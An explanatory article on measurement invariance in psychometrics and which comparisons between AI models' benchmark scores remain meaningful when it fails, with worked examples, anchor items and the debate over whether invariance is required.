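# Which comparisons between AI models survive when measurement invariance fails

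## Scores, latent traits and the levels of measurement invariance

In psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, measurement invariance is a condition that a test must meet if its scores are used to compare groups. A test meets it when respondents with the same level of the trait being tested, such as an ability or an attitude, have the same distribution of scores on its questions, whichever group they come from. Psychologists developed the idea for comparisons between sexes, countries and languages. It matters for artificial intelligence because benchmarks are tests too. Language models answer the questions, developers publish the percentage of right answers, and readers conclude that one model is more capable than another. That conclusion is justified only if the benchmark works the same way for both models. When it doesn't, only some comparisons remain meaningful.

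Models with similar total scores can succeed on different problems, as Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. They analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 reasoning problems and report two models whose totals differ by only 14 problems. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects that has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on legal questions raises a model's average but hardly raises its general intelligence. Since developers train their models on different data and to different degrees, Sühr and colleagues conclude that nobody can assume invariance between models.

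### The measurement model

An item is one question, task or scenario that yields one scored response, and a composite score is the sum or average of such responses. Behind the scores psychometricians posit a latent trait, the unobserved capability or disposition that the items are there to measure. The simplest link between the two is a straight line:

item score = intercept + loading × trait + residual, or X = τ + λθ + ε.

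The intercept τ is the expected score when the trait θ is zero. The loading λ is how much the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. With an intercept of 5 and a loading of 1, a respondent at trait level 2 has an expected score of 7. The residual ε covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck or knowledge that only this item needs. A latent trait has no natural unit or zero, so the analyst has to choose both, often by giving one group a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

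A straight line fits badly when an item is simply right or wrong, because a probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics for such items, bends the line into an S-shaped logistic curve:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aθ + d))).

Here the discrimination, a, corresponds to the loading, and the easiness, d, corresponds to the intercept. With a = 1 and d = 0, the chance of a right answer is 50% at trait level 0, 73% at level 1 and 88% at level 2, so the same gain in ability adds fewer percentage points near the top. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, write the exponent as a(θ − b), where b is the item's difficulty; the two forms are equivalent when d = −ab. They also fit a simpler version with the same discrimination for every item and a more complex one that sets a minimum chance of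 a right answer to account for lucky guesses.

Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used both families of model to check invariance in mood ratings from Minnesota and China. They note that putting the two places on a common scale requires full or at least partial invariance of the items.

### Meredith's definition and the four levels

The standard definition comes from the psychologist William Meredith. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, credits it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. Let X be the item scores, W the latent trait and V the variable that sorts respondents into groups. The scores are measurement invariant with respect to V if

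F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for all values of x, w and v, where F is the cumulative distribution function. Once the trait is known, in other words, group membership carries no further information about the scores. The groups may still differ in the trait itself, even widely. And the condition covers the whole distribution, so equal averages at equal trait levels do not suffice.

Analysts usually test the parameters of the linear model one set at a time rather than testing whole distributions. Each set of parameters corresponds to a level of invariance. For example, the tasks might require free-text answers, which a judge, usually another language model, scores from 0 to 10.

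*Configural invariance* requires the same items to measure the same traits in every group, though loadings and intercepts can differ. It fails if half of the tasks were in model B's training data but not in model A's, because those tasks then measure memory in B and skill in A.

*Metric invariance* is configural invariance plus equal loadings. Suppose the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and collects its answers, cuts B off at a length A never reaches. Extra skill then raises B's score on a long task by less than it raises A's.

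If loadings are equal and the intercepts are too, the test has *scalar invariance*. A judge with a taste for B's style on one task, who adds the same bonus at every level of skill, breaks it. (For answers on a short ordered scale, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) puts thresholds in the place of intercepts.)

*Strict invariance* also requires equal residual variances. A and B might have the same expected mark at every level of skill, but B's marks might scatter more widely around it, for example because its answers vary more from one attempt to the next. Meredith thought this mattered for fairness because, if a score decides admission, equally qualified candidates from the two groups have different chances of getting in when one group's scores are noisier.

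Roughly, equal loadings permit comparisons of change and association, and equal intercepts permit comparisons of means. Terminology varies. Meredith's "strong" factorial invariance corresponds to the scalar level. His "weak measurement invariance" concerns means and variances at a given trait level, whereas many later authors use "weak" for equal loadings.

The usual test starts with a configural model, which leaves the loadings, intercepts and residual variances free to differ between groups. The analyst then forces the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, then the residual variances, checking how much the fit worsens at each step. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) did this for men and women whose questionnaire answers came from language models. The comparative fit index, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.954 for the configural model, 0.953 with equal loadings, 0.932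 with equal intercepts and 0.931 with equal residual variances. A common rule, which *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) applies to a human sample, allows a drop of about 0.010 per step. Equal intercepts fail by that rule because the index drops by 0.021. The last level also fails, even though the index drops by only 0.001 more, because each level includes the constraints of the ones below it.

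Sometimes even the first level of invariance cannot be established. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises work in which three language models took a human personality inventory. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers did not show the five-factor grouping of items found in human data. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) proposed comparing Llama models with GPT models as groups but did not do so, because no model of human personality acceptably fitted any of the language-model data.

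Strict invariance makes the mean and variance of each item at every trait level equal across groups. If the residuals are normal, the whole distribution is then equal, as Meredith's definition requires. Meredith made a slightly weaker claim, asserting without proof that strict invariance almost certainly brings equal conditional means and variances. For items scored right or wrong, he assumed a continuous hidden response behind each answer, and the answer counts as right once that response crosses a threshold. An item then has the same curve in every group if and only if the hidden responses are strictly invariant. This is because more scatter around the threshold flattens the curve, which looks exactly like lower discrimination.

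### Differential item functioning and anchor items

Invariance can also fail at a single item. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an item is easier or harder for one group than for another at the same level of the latent trait. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal*, screened HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour, for DIF between closed models and models with openly available weights. The closed models had a mean score of 0.776 and the open ones 0.507, but the screen flagged no items once the models were matched on estimated ability. A shift in the raw answers to an item is not enough to establish DIF. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares Chinese and English answers item by item, but does not present the shifts as conventional DIF because it makes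 no adjustment for a trait.

Matching on the trait requires a scale that both groups share, which has to be built from the items themselves. The analyst chooses anchor items, assumes that they work identically in all groups, and judges the remaining items against them. Dhar and colleagues, who studied translated benchmarks, used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank changed least across languages. They used these anchors to put English and each other language on one scale, then tested every remaining item for a shift in difficulty. This method allows ability to differ between languages. However, a stable rank is evidence that an item works the same way in every language, not a guarantee. If all the anchors had become harder in Swahili by the same amount, the change would have appeared as lower ability in Swahili.

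### Groups and respondents among AI models

In human testing, a respondent is a person and a group is a set of persons. Meredith allows any grouping variable except one that is a function of the scores themselves. Strong or strict invariance therefore cannot hold between the top and bottom halves of a leaderboard, however good the benchmark is. Wu, Li and Zumbo count interventions, and the same respondents at different times, among the possible groups. For AI models, researchers don't agree on what the respondent is. Sühr and colleagues observe that some researchers treat a model as one individual and others treat it as a whole population, and ask them to justify the choice. Researchers currently use three designs.

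One design treats a single model as the group and its *repeated runs or personas* as the respondents. Repeated runs are easy to collect, but they differ only through random sampling, which may produce very little variation. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality inventory 100 times. It gave the same answer every time on 18 items, so their loadings could not be estimated. An item about inventiveness had a loading of 0.25 on open-mindedness, compared with 0.60 in a human sample, so the trait accounted for about 6% of the item's variance instead of 36%. Personas, which are descriptions of a person that the prompt tells the model to adopt, create more variation, but that variation comes from the prompt writer. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), invariance with humans depended on both the model and the prompt. When the personas drew on people's answers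 to experiments on heuristics and biases, Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b reached configural invariance with humans, but Qwen 3.5 Plus did not.

A second design takes *model families as groups*, with released versions or checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) as respondents. The respondents then differ in size and age, which are differences that buyers and regulators care about. The difficulty is finding enough models. Stewart and colleagues had 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. When they matched models on one overall refusal score, 13 of 398 items showed DIF between the two developers. When they scored direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text separately, only one flag remained. This drop would be expected if the overall score had mixed several traits, but they acknowledge that the narrower scores could also have absorbed real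 differences between the developers.

The remaining design treats *protocols as groups*. A protocol is the fixed set of conditions for an evaluation: prompt format, number of solved examples and scoring rule. The same models answer under each protocol, so every respondent appears in every group and the variation is between models. Dhar and colleagues used this design with languages instead of protocols, running 102 models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The rank order of item difficulties agreed moderately across languages (0.544, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the rank order of item discriminations agreed poorly (0.185). This casts more doubt on the loadings than on the intercepts. It is not a formal test of metric invariance, because the discrimination ranks would be pure noise if all items discriminated equally well. However, the estimates agreed strongly between two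 halves of the model pool within each language, which is evidence against that explanation.

Protocols cause problems when nobody records them as groups. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook notes that a row in an AI response table often represents a model combined with a scaffold (or harness), so the estimated "ability" partly reflects the scaffold.

### A running example

In an invented example, models A and B answer four items. Each model is treated as a group, such as a large number of runs, whose trait values have a variance of 1 around the model's mean. For both models, every item has an intercept of 5, a loading of 1 and a residual variance of 1. The true trait mean is 0.2 for A and 0 for B, so A is better by 0.2 standard deviations.

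In variant 1, a scalar failure, B's intercept on item 4 is 6.2. In variant 2, a metric failure, B's loading on item 4 is 0.5 and its intercept stays at 5. Everything else is unchanged.

| Expected score on item 4 | Trait −1 | Trait 0 | Trait 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Model B, variant 1 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Model B, variant 2 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Variant 1 adds the same amount to B's score at every trait level, enough to put its average score above A's. Variant 2 raises B's scores at trait levels below zero and lowers them above zero, which mainly affects changes and correlations. The intercepts in variant 2 are equal only because of where zero lies. Moving the zero up by one unit makes them 6 for A and 5.5 for B, so it makes little sense to compare intercepts unless the loadings are equal.

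Variant 1 also shows that the estimates depend on which items the analyst chooses as anchors. B's expected scores on the four items are 5, 5, 5 and 6.2. An analyst who anchors on items 1 to 3 correctly finds that B has a trait mean of 0 and that item 4 favours B. Anchoring on item 4 instead gives B a trait mean of 1.2 and an intercept of 3.8 on each of the other three items. Both accounts fit the average scores equally well, so choosing between them requires a reason to trust some items over others.

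If the groups have 21 and 11 independent respondents, matching the numbers of models in Stewart and colleagues' study, and the trait values are known, the standard error of a difference between the groups in intercept or loading is about √(1/21 + 1/11) = 0.37. The gap of 1.2 in variant 1 is more than three standard errors, so a test would usually detect it. A test would detect the gap of 0.5 in variant 2 at the 5% level only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would take some 63 respondents per group. Real tests have less power, since they must estimate the traits from the same items and correct for testing many items at once.

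Related models weaken the evidence further. Sühr and colleagues mention some 4,500 entries on one public leaderboard, many of which descend from very few pre-trained models. Suppose that 20 checkpoints come in families of four and that residuals within a family correlate at 0.5. An estimate of an item's average from these 20 is only as precise as one from 8 unrelated models. A test that treats all 20 as independent therefore understates its error and produces more false positives. Stewart and colleagues warn that such clustering may have inflated the differences between developers that they found under the single score.

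## Which comparisons each level of invariance permits

A test with enough independent respondents can show which level of invariance two models reach. The comparisons that level permits then follow from algebra. The analyst chooses a zero and a unit for the trait, and this choice is harmless if it applies to both models. But only the items can put both models on the same scale, and if the items work differently in the two models, each model may end up with its own scale.

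### The unknown zero and the unknown unit

Take the items as one model answers them, with expected scores of τ + λθ. An analyst can re-express the trait on a new scale, θ* = c + kθ. The constant c moves the zero, and k changes the unit. (k must be positive, so that more of the trait still means higher scores.) If the analyst also changes each loading to λ/k and each intercept to τ − λc/k, every expected score stays the same:

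(τ − λc/k) + (λ/k)(c + kθ) = τ + λθ.

Both scales fit the data equally well, however much data there is. Model A has its own constants, c_A and k_A, and model B has c_B and k_B. The two pairs are related only if the item parameters are required to be equal for both models.

Configural invariance doesn't require equal loadings or intercepts, so each model's zero and unit can be anything. Metric invariance requires equal loadings, which stay equal after rescaling only if k_A = k_B, so the models share a unit but not necessarily a zero. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, which stay equal only if c_A = c_B, so the models share a zero as well. An online textbook chapter, *Measurement Invariance*, calls the metric level "measurement unit equivalence" and the scalar level "full score equivalence".

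Thermometers work the same way. Suppose one city reports its temperature in degrees Celsius and another in kelvins, and nobody knows the offset between the scales. A rise of 10 is the same in both cities, but you can't tell from readings of 20 and 290 which city is warmer. If the second city uses Fahrenheit instead and nobody knows the size of its unit either, the sizes of rises can't be compared directly, because a rise of 10 in the first city equals a rise of 18 in the second. A rise in temperature still appears as a rise on either scale, and a rise twice as large as yesterday's still appears twice as large.

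A comparison survives if its truth stays the same whatever values the unknown constants take. Suppose an upgrade takes model A's trait level from 0.2 to 0.8 and model B's from 0 to 0.3. If only metric invariance holds, B's levels could equally be 1.2 and 1.5, which would put B ahead both times. The gains are still 0.6 and 0.3, so A gained twice as much. If the unit is unknown too, B's gain of 0.3 could be 0.9, more than A's. The analyst can still tell that B improved. If a second upgrade adds 0.15 to B's level, it adds half as much as the first in any unit.

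### The permitted comparisons

| Comparison | What rescaling does to it | Scalar | Metric only | Configural only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two models has the higher trait mean (ranking) | Can reverse it if c_A ≠ c_B | Yes | No | No |
| Size of the gap between two models' means | Adds c_A − c_B, even in a common unit | Yes | No | No |
| Whether two models reach the same fixed trait level | Moves each model by its own c | Yes | No | No |
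| Size of a within-model change, A against B | Multiplies each by its own k | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trait variance, A against B | Multiplies each by its own k² | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unstandardised slope or covariance, A against B | Multiplies or divides each by its own k | Yes | Yes | No |
| Direction of a within-model change | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ratio of two changes in one model | Nothing, because k cancels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
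| Latent correlation, A against B | Nothing, because c and k cancel | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With metric invariance alone, an analyst can learn that B gained more than A, but not whether B was catching up or pulling away.

Comparing changes also requires each model's own scale to stay the same between the two tests. If B's upgrade included training on the benchmark's answers, its intercepts rose. Its scores could then have gone up without any gain in skill, so even the direction of its change in skill is uncertain.

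A slope might be how much the trait rises each time a model's reasoning time doubles. The second variable, here reasoning time, must mean the same thing for both models, as time in seconds does. If the second variable is another latent trait, its loadings must also be equal across models.

Not all researchers accept that comparisons need invariance, but those who do broadly agree on what the metric and scalar levels permit. Baumgartner and Weijters (2019), in *Measurement in Marketing*, restate the rules that Steenkamp and Baumgartner published in 1998, which are that comparing relationships between traits requires metric invariance and that comparing trait means requires scalar invariance. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, give the same rules and specify that the relationships must be unstandardised. The algebra supports these rules.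 It also implies that the rule for relationships covers changes within a model, because a change is a slope on a variable that equals 0 before the upgrade and 1 after it.

Robitzsch (2022), in *Estimation Methods of the Multiple-Group One-Dimensional Factor Model*, gives a separate proof for trait variances, starting with the simplest case, in which all items share one loading and only the intercepts differ between groups. In this case, the data uniquely determine each group's trait variance, but determining the group means requires a further constraint.

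At the configural level, Leitgöb and colleagues allow no comparison at all, because any difference could be an artefact of method. Reise and colleagues want a common scale before anyone compares a trait's correlates across groups. Both positions are stricter than the algebra requires, since latent correlations don't depend on the units, but the caution is reasonable. A configural test can show that the same grouping of items fits both models' data, not that the items measure the same trait. If proof tasks have the highest loadings in model A and recall tasks have the highest in model B, latent correlations of 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B may concern different mixes of skills. Comparing the correlations therefore requires separate grounds for believing that the trait is the same, such as a close reading of the tasks and of the models' errors.

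Dividing a change by the model's own trait standard deviation also removes the unit, but B's standardised change can then exceed A's only because B's runs vary less.

For right-or-wrong items, the same argument applies to aθ + d. It covers changes in the trait but not changes in percentage points, because those also depend on where on the S-shaped curve a model starts. For items with a few ordered categories, Baumgartner and Weijters thought it was not entirely clear what type and degree of invariance comparisons need.

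### Why data cannot separate DIF from a trait difference

Each item tells the analyst one thing about the two models' means, namely the gap between their average scores on that item. When the loadings are equal,

gap on the item = loading × trait gap + DIF on the item.

Four items give four observed gaps, but the trait gap and the DIF in each item make five unknowns. For any trait gap, some set of DIF values reproduces the four observed gaps exactly. More runs make the observed gaps more precise but don't add an equation. More items don't help either, because each new item adds another unknown DIF value.

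The problem is hardest to notice when DIF is the same on every item. In the running example, A is better by 0.2. If the judge likes B's style enough to add half a point to its mark on every task, B averages 5.5 on each item and A averages 5.2. B's averages, variances and correlations are then exactly what an AI model with a trait mean of 0.5 and no DIF would produce. A measurement model with equal loadings and intercepts therefore fits perfectly, and the analyst concludes that B leads by 0.3. Passing a test of scalar invariance means that the items are consistent with one another, which they also are when they all share the same bias.

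If the judge adds 0.5 to B's scores on three tasks and 1.7 on the fourth, we can tell from the data that the fourth task favours B by 1.2 more than the others do, but we can't detect the 0.5 that all four tasks share.

This limits what Stewart and colleagues can establish with their screen of HarmBench, which flagged no items as working differently for closed and open models. The two kinds of model may really differ in the trait, but a filter that shifted the closed models' scores uniformly across all prompts would also have produced no flags.

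Units have the same problem. If every loading in B is 0.5 and its trait variance is 1, any two items have a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. Loadings of 1 and a trait variance of 0.25 give the same covariance. Both versions of B pass a test of metric invariance against A, whose loadings are all 1. But a given change in B's scores means twice as large a trait change in the first version as in the second. Comparisons of change therefore also depend on an assumption about the items.

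Statistical software reports a trait gap anyway, because every estimation method adds an assumption. Robitzsch works out what several methods assume. Least squares with equal weights, for example, makes the DIF average out to zero within each group. In variant 1 of the running example, where only item 4 favours B, least squares puts B ahead by 0.1, the same as the gap between the plain averages. If a method instead keeps the number of items with DIF as small as possible, it attributes the discrepancy to item 4 and puts A ahead by 0.2. Partial invariance assumes that some items are invariant and lets the rest differ. Robitzsch concludes that researchers have no justification for preferring it to the alternatives. That is right if they have only the scores, but an analyst who discovers that item 4 was in B's training data has a good reason to prefer the estimate that puts A ahead.

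### What a few valid anchors restore

Each anchor removes one unknown. In variant 1, if item 1 has no DIF and a loading of 1, the trait gap equals the gap on that item, 5.2 − 5.0 = 0.2 in A's favour. DIF on the other items then follows by subtraction. The anchor's equal loading gives both models the same unit and its equal intercept gives them the same zero, so one valid anchor is enough to make trait means, gaps and rankings comparable again. An item with an equal loading but an unequal intercept restores only the unit, so it allows only the comparisons that metric invariance permits.

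In *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, Zheng (2026) therefore requires at least one invariant item. Baumgartner and Weijters, again following the 1998 paper, require at least two per trait and would prefer most of the items to be invariant. With a single anchor, the estimated trait gap depends entirely on that item, whereas a second anchor provides a check. If two proposed anchors imply clearly different gaps, at least one of them is invalid. If they agree, both may be valid, or they may share the same bias.

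Extra anchors also improve precision. With 100 independent runs per model in the running example, a trait gap estimated from one anchor has a standard error of 0.20, as large as A's true lead. Three anchors reduce it to 0.16. Even a perfect measure of each run's trait level would leave it at 0.14, because that level varies between runs.

Zheng applied the method to a common four-item scale of authoritarianism, on which Black Americans score higher than White Americans even though they express more egalitarian policy preferences. The items ask which qualities people value in children, so someone who chooses respect for elders may be expressing a family norm rather than a belief in hierarchy. Zheng looked for items that worked the same way in both groups, used them as anchors and let the others differ. The gap in the trait shrank but did not disappear, so the uneven items alone probably did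 not produce it. A bias common to all the items is harder to rule out. They all concern child-rearing, and the search for anchors would not have detected a norm that raised the answers to every item.

Zheng also describes a simulation with eight items, in which the true trait gap is 0.2 and four items have shifted thresholds. A plain average mixes the shifts into the gap, and so does a statistical model that assumes full invariance. A statistical model anchored on the other four items can separate the shifts from the gap. The simulation makes these anchor items valid by design, but an analyst with real data has to find them. For language models, good candidates are tasks written after both models finished training and marked by a fixed rule. Leaked answers and a judge's taste then can't favour one model, although a difference in harness still could.

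Anchors correct the estimate of the trait but not the composite score. In variant 1, B's plain average is still 5.3 and A's is still 5.2, even though the anchors show that A is better. *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups*, a simulation study, found that unequal intercepts substantially affect differences between composite means. A leaderboard that publishes percentages of correct answers therefore benefits from anchors only if it drops the faulty items or reports trait estimates.

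### Comparing single models by their scores

When the groups are developers and the respondents are their models, scalar invariance permits comparisons of averages, such as whether one developer's models are more capable on average than another's. But leaderboards compare individual models, and Sočan (2026) shows in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that scalar invariance is not enough to compare individual respondents by their sum scores.

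Scalar invariance guarantees that two models with the same trait level have the same expected score, whoever built them. But someone reading a leaderboard wants to infer trait levels from scores, which requires what Sočan calls person comparison invariance. This means that respondents with the same sum score have the same expected trait level, whichever group they belong to.

The two conditions differ because scores contain noise. A high score from a model in a weak family is more likely to owe something to luck than the same score from a model in a strong family. In the linear model, the best estimate of a respondent's trait level is a weighted average of the group's mean and the level that the score indicates:

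expected trait = (1 − ω) × group mean + ω × C.

Here C is the sum score minus the sum of the intercepts, divided by the sum of the loadings. The weight ω is the reliability of the sum score, the share of its variance that the trait accounts for. The four items in the running example have ω = 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8.

Now take two models with the same score, one from a reference group R, whose trait mean is set to zero, and one from another group F, whose mean is κ. Their expected trait levels differ by

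κ(1 − ω_F) + (ω_F − ω_R) × C.

This is zero at every score only if the groups have equal trait means and equal omegas. Meredith called strict invariance essential for comparing individuals, but it is not sufficient, because the groups' trait means and omegas can still differ. Omega depends on how widely trait values vary within a group. However, only the sums of the loadings and intercepts enter the formula, so DIF in opposite directions on different items can cancel out.

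Suppose F's models average 0.5 standard deviations above R's and both omegas are 0.8. A model from F then has an expected trait level 0.1 standard deviations higher than a model from R with the same score. If F's omega is only 0.7, the difference is 0.15 − 0.1 × C, where C is the shared score. This difference is 0.35 at a low score of C = −2 and zero at C = 1.5.

Sočan tentatively treats differences below 0.2 standard deviations as negligible, and by that standard the effect is often negligible. He calculated the effect for omegas of 0.7 to 0.9 in the reference group and scores within two standard deviations of that group's mean. When the omegas were equal, the effect stayed below the threshold even for groups whose means differed by 0.5. It also did so when the means differed by no more than 0.2 and the omegas by no more than 0.05.

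In a comparison of real data from more and less educated people on a ten-item resilience scale, the group means differed by 0.342 and the reliabilities (omega) were 0.788 and 0.840. Only scores of 12 or lower, on a scale from 0 to 40, were notably biased. The formula assumes that each item's score changes linearly with the trait being measured and has constant noise, so it is only approximate when accuracies are close to 100%.

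Adding items to a benchmark raises omega, but even a long benchmark can have a low omega when the models in a group are closely matched. A test of 100 items like those in the running example has an omega of 0.99 when the trait standard deviation is 1, but only 0.5 when it is 0.1. For two families with this smaller standard deviation and means 0.1 apart, equal scores imply expected trait levels that differ by 0.05, or half of a family's standard deviation. The effect is therefore largest among closely matched models, such as those competing for the top of a leaderboard.

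An analyst could correct for it by pulling each score towards the average of the developer's other models, but two models with identical answers would then rank differently because of who built them. *Are Factor Scores Measurement Invariant?* advises caution about using such shrunken scores to compare samples, even when the statistical model behind them accounts for noninvariance. A longer test is a better remedy. With 1,000 items instead of 100, omega in the closely matched families rises from 0.5 to 0.91, and the difference at equal scores falls from 0.05 to 0.009.

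## Whether invariance is needed for a comparison at all

The rules about levels of invariance govern comparisons of traits. Not every comparison is of that kind, and researchers disagree about whether even trait comparisons need invariance. The argument for requiring it runs as follows:

1. A comparison between groups is about a latent trait.
2. If a test is not invariant, a difference in scores mixes a difference in the trait with a difference in how the test works.
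3. So nobody can meaningfully compare scores from a noninvariant test.

Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues hold in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* that comparisons of latent means are meaningful and unbiased only if the scale is invariant, and Leitgöb and colleagues agree. But the conclusion needs a further premise, that nobody can remove the measurement difference or show that it is too small to matter. The two stated premises also have exceptions.

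### Comparisons without a latent trait

Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, argue that researchers can compare groups without invariance. When a test is fully invariant, the gap between two groups is the same on every item, after allowing for the loadings. If the gap varies, it still has an average. They compare this to treatments that work better for some people than for others. A drug that lowers blood pressure by 10 points in women and 4 in men has an average effect of 7 points in a population with equal numbers of both. That average depends on the population, just as the average gap between two models depends on which items the test includes and how they are weighted.

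Defenders of invariance reply that a comparison should reflect true differences rather than measurement differences. Robitzsch and Lüdtke answer that researchers have to infer the true differences from the scores, so each method's assumptions about DIF define the comparison. On their view, the two methods that gave different results for variant 1 of the running example, equal weights and partial invariance, make different comparisons, and neither is biased.

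They also think that dropping uneven items can do harm. Suppose B is unusually good at debugging relative to its other coding skills. Debugging tasks will show DIF in B's favour, but debugging is part of coding, so a score without those tasks measures something narrower. With more than two models, partial invariance also links different pairs through different items. If item 4 is uneven for B and item 1 is uneven for C, then items 1 to 3 link A to B, while items 2 to 4 link A to C.

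Robitzsch and Lüdtke would keep an item unless there is a substantive reason to drop it, and would count variation in the gap between models across items as a source of uncertainty. In variant 1, B trails A by 0.2 on three items and leads by 1.0 on the fourth. If the four items are a sample from a larger set, the choice of items alone gives B's average lead of 0.1 a standard error of 0.3, so neither model is clearly ahead.

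A comparison can therefore be well defined without invariance, but this doesn't establish that it concerns anything beyond the items. Robitzsch and Lüdtke accept that researchers need non-statistical evidence that items are equivalent, for example that a translation matches the original.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance*, criticise invariance testing in research on cultural values. They treat a values index as *formative*, meaning that its items make up the construct instead of reflecting a common cause. Alcohol consumption is formative in this sense, since a survey can add up units of beer, wine and spirits whether or not people who drink more beer also drink more wine. Equal loadings are therefore irrelevant. An average score on law and chemistry questions is arguably formative too.

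Meuleman and colleagues (2023) replied in defence of the tests in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They say their opponents give too little theoretical argument for treating values as formative and do not discuss how this makes an instrument harder to validate. The objection also applies to benchmarks. A formative score is defined entirely by its items and weights, so a developer who presents the average as a measure of general intelligence is claiming that the items share a common cause.

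### What a failed test shows

The second premise assumes that a failed invariance test means the items work differently between groups. Welzel and colleagues argue that a main source of failure is instead the arithmetic of measuring groups with very different averages on a scale with a fixed top and bottom.

A right-or-wrong item can have the same response curve in two groups and still fail a test of metric invariance. If its discrimination is 1 and its easiness is 0 in both groups, the chance of a right answer rises by about 0.25 per unit of the trait near trait level 0, but by only about 0.05 near level 3, where the chance is already 95%. A linear model fitted to one group clustered near level 0 and another near level 3 would give loadings of roughly 0.25 and 0.05, and we would reject metric invariance.

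This mistake is easy to make with benchmarks on which strong models score close to 100%. A statistical model that suits the items avoids it. With enough data, a logistic model would find the same discrimination and easiness in both groups. The arithmetic is therefore an objection to linear tests of bounded scores and doesn't refute the requirement of invariance. In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) maintain that such artefacts make the standard diagnostics inconclusive when group means differ. Even if they are right, an inconclusive test doesn't establish that the items are equivalent.

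Even a sound test shows only that the parameters differ. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) criticises the usual procedure for revealing nothing about why invariance fails. The reason matters because an analyst should drop a task whose answer leaked to B but may want to keep one that draws on B's strength in debugging.

### Whether the difference is large enough to matter

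Welzel and colleagues also argue that the problem largely doesn't affect group averages, because individual errors cancel out. Random errors do cancel, but DIF usually doesn't. In variant 1, item 4 raises B's average by 0.3 whether the analyst has 100 runs or 10,000.

These critics would judge an index by its links with other variables rather than by invariance tests. Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, call such links the prime criterion of validity. They report that a construct can show no convergence among individuals' answers and still be strongly linked to other variables at the country level. For a benchmark, the equivalent would be a correlation across models between its scores and something that matters, such as performance at work.

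Meuleman and colleagues object that this kind of validation already assumes comparable scores, and they give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distort the conclusions. The objection is strong, because if a judge gives higher marks to a style that customers also like, its marks will track sales even if they don't measure skill.

Researchers also disagree about what to do with data that fail the test. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, quotes a 2024 article by Funder and Gardiner, who call the "prohibitionist tone" of the discussion unhelpful and unscientific. They fear that researchers who take the trouble to collect data in several countries will fare worse than those who collect it only on their home campus. AI developers face a similar incentive, since those who test only in English never have to show that their translated items work. That incentive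 is a good reason to keep the data, but it doesn't make the scores comparable.

Bratt measured how much the choice of score matters. He used the European Social Survey, with 546,954 respondents from 39 countries in 11 rounds between 2002 and 2024. Respondents answered three questions about trust in other people and three about trust in political institutions, all on a scale from 0 to 10. He compared each country's plain average with a factor score from *alignment*, a method that lets item parameters differ between countries but keeps them as similar as the data allow.

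Scalar invariance did not hold across countries. In the model that produced the factor scores, alignment flagged about 30% to 66% of the parameters as noninvariant, depending on the round. The two kinds of country score still correlated at 0.994 to 0.999 for social trust and 0.983 to 0.998 for political trust.

How reassuring this is depends on how far apart the groups are. Suppose the factor scores are correct and the plain averages add an unrelated error. A correlation of 0.99 then means the errors are about one seventh as large as the spread between countries, measured in standard deviations. If countries differ widely in trust, even items that work quite differently across countries leave their broad order intact.

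Changes within a country tend to be smaller, and the agreement was less dependable for them. Most correlations over time were above 0.98, but for political trust the correlation was 0.904 in the UK and 0.786 in Belgium. By the same calculation, the errors for Belgium were almost 80% as large as the real changes. The plain averages also made the results look too certain. For political trust, the overlap between different countries' confidence intervals was 2.1% to 5.8% with plain averages and 3.5% to 10.1% with factor scores.

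Bratt concludes that plain averages can be enough to describe group differences, but that researchers should check them case by case. But agreement between the two scores is limited evidence, because both come from the same answers, and anything that shifts all the answers in one country shifts both scores.

### Why a passed test is not enough

In *Measurement Invariance is Not Sufficient for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons*, Raykov (2024) responded to Robitzsch and Lüdtke by disputing the converse claim, that invariance is sufficient for such comparisons. He showed that, within the common factor model, invariance does not in general guarantee comparable constructs in all groups.

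Suppose model A solves four puzzles by working them out and model B solves them by recalling similar ones, but the puzzles' loadings and intercepts happen to match across the two models. The puzzles would pass a test of invariance, but the difference between the models' factor means would compare reasoning in A with memory in B. Raykov suggests that matching the meaning of items in cross-cultural research may require linguists, ethnologists or social anthropologists.

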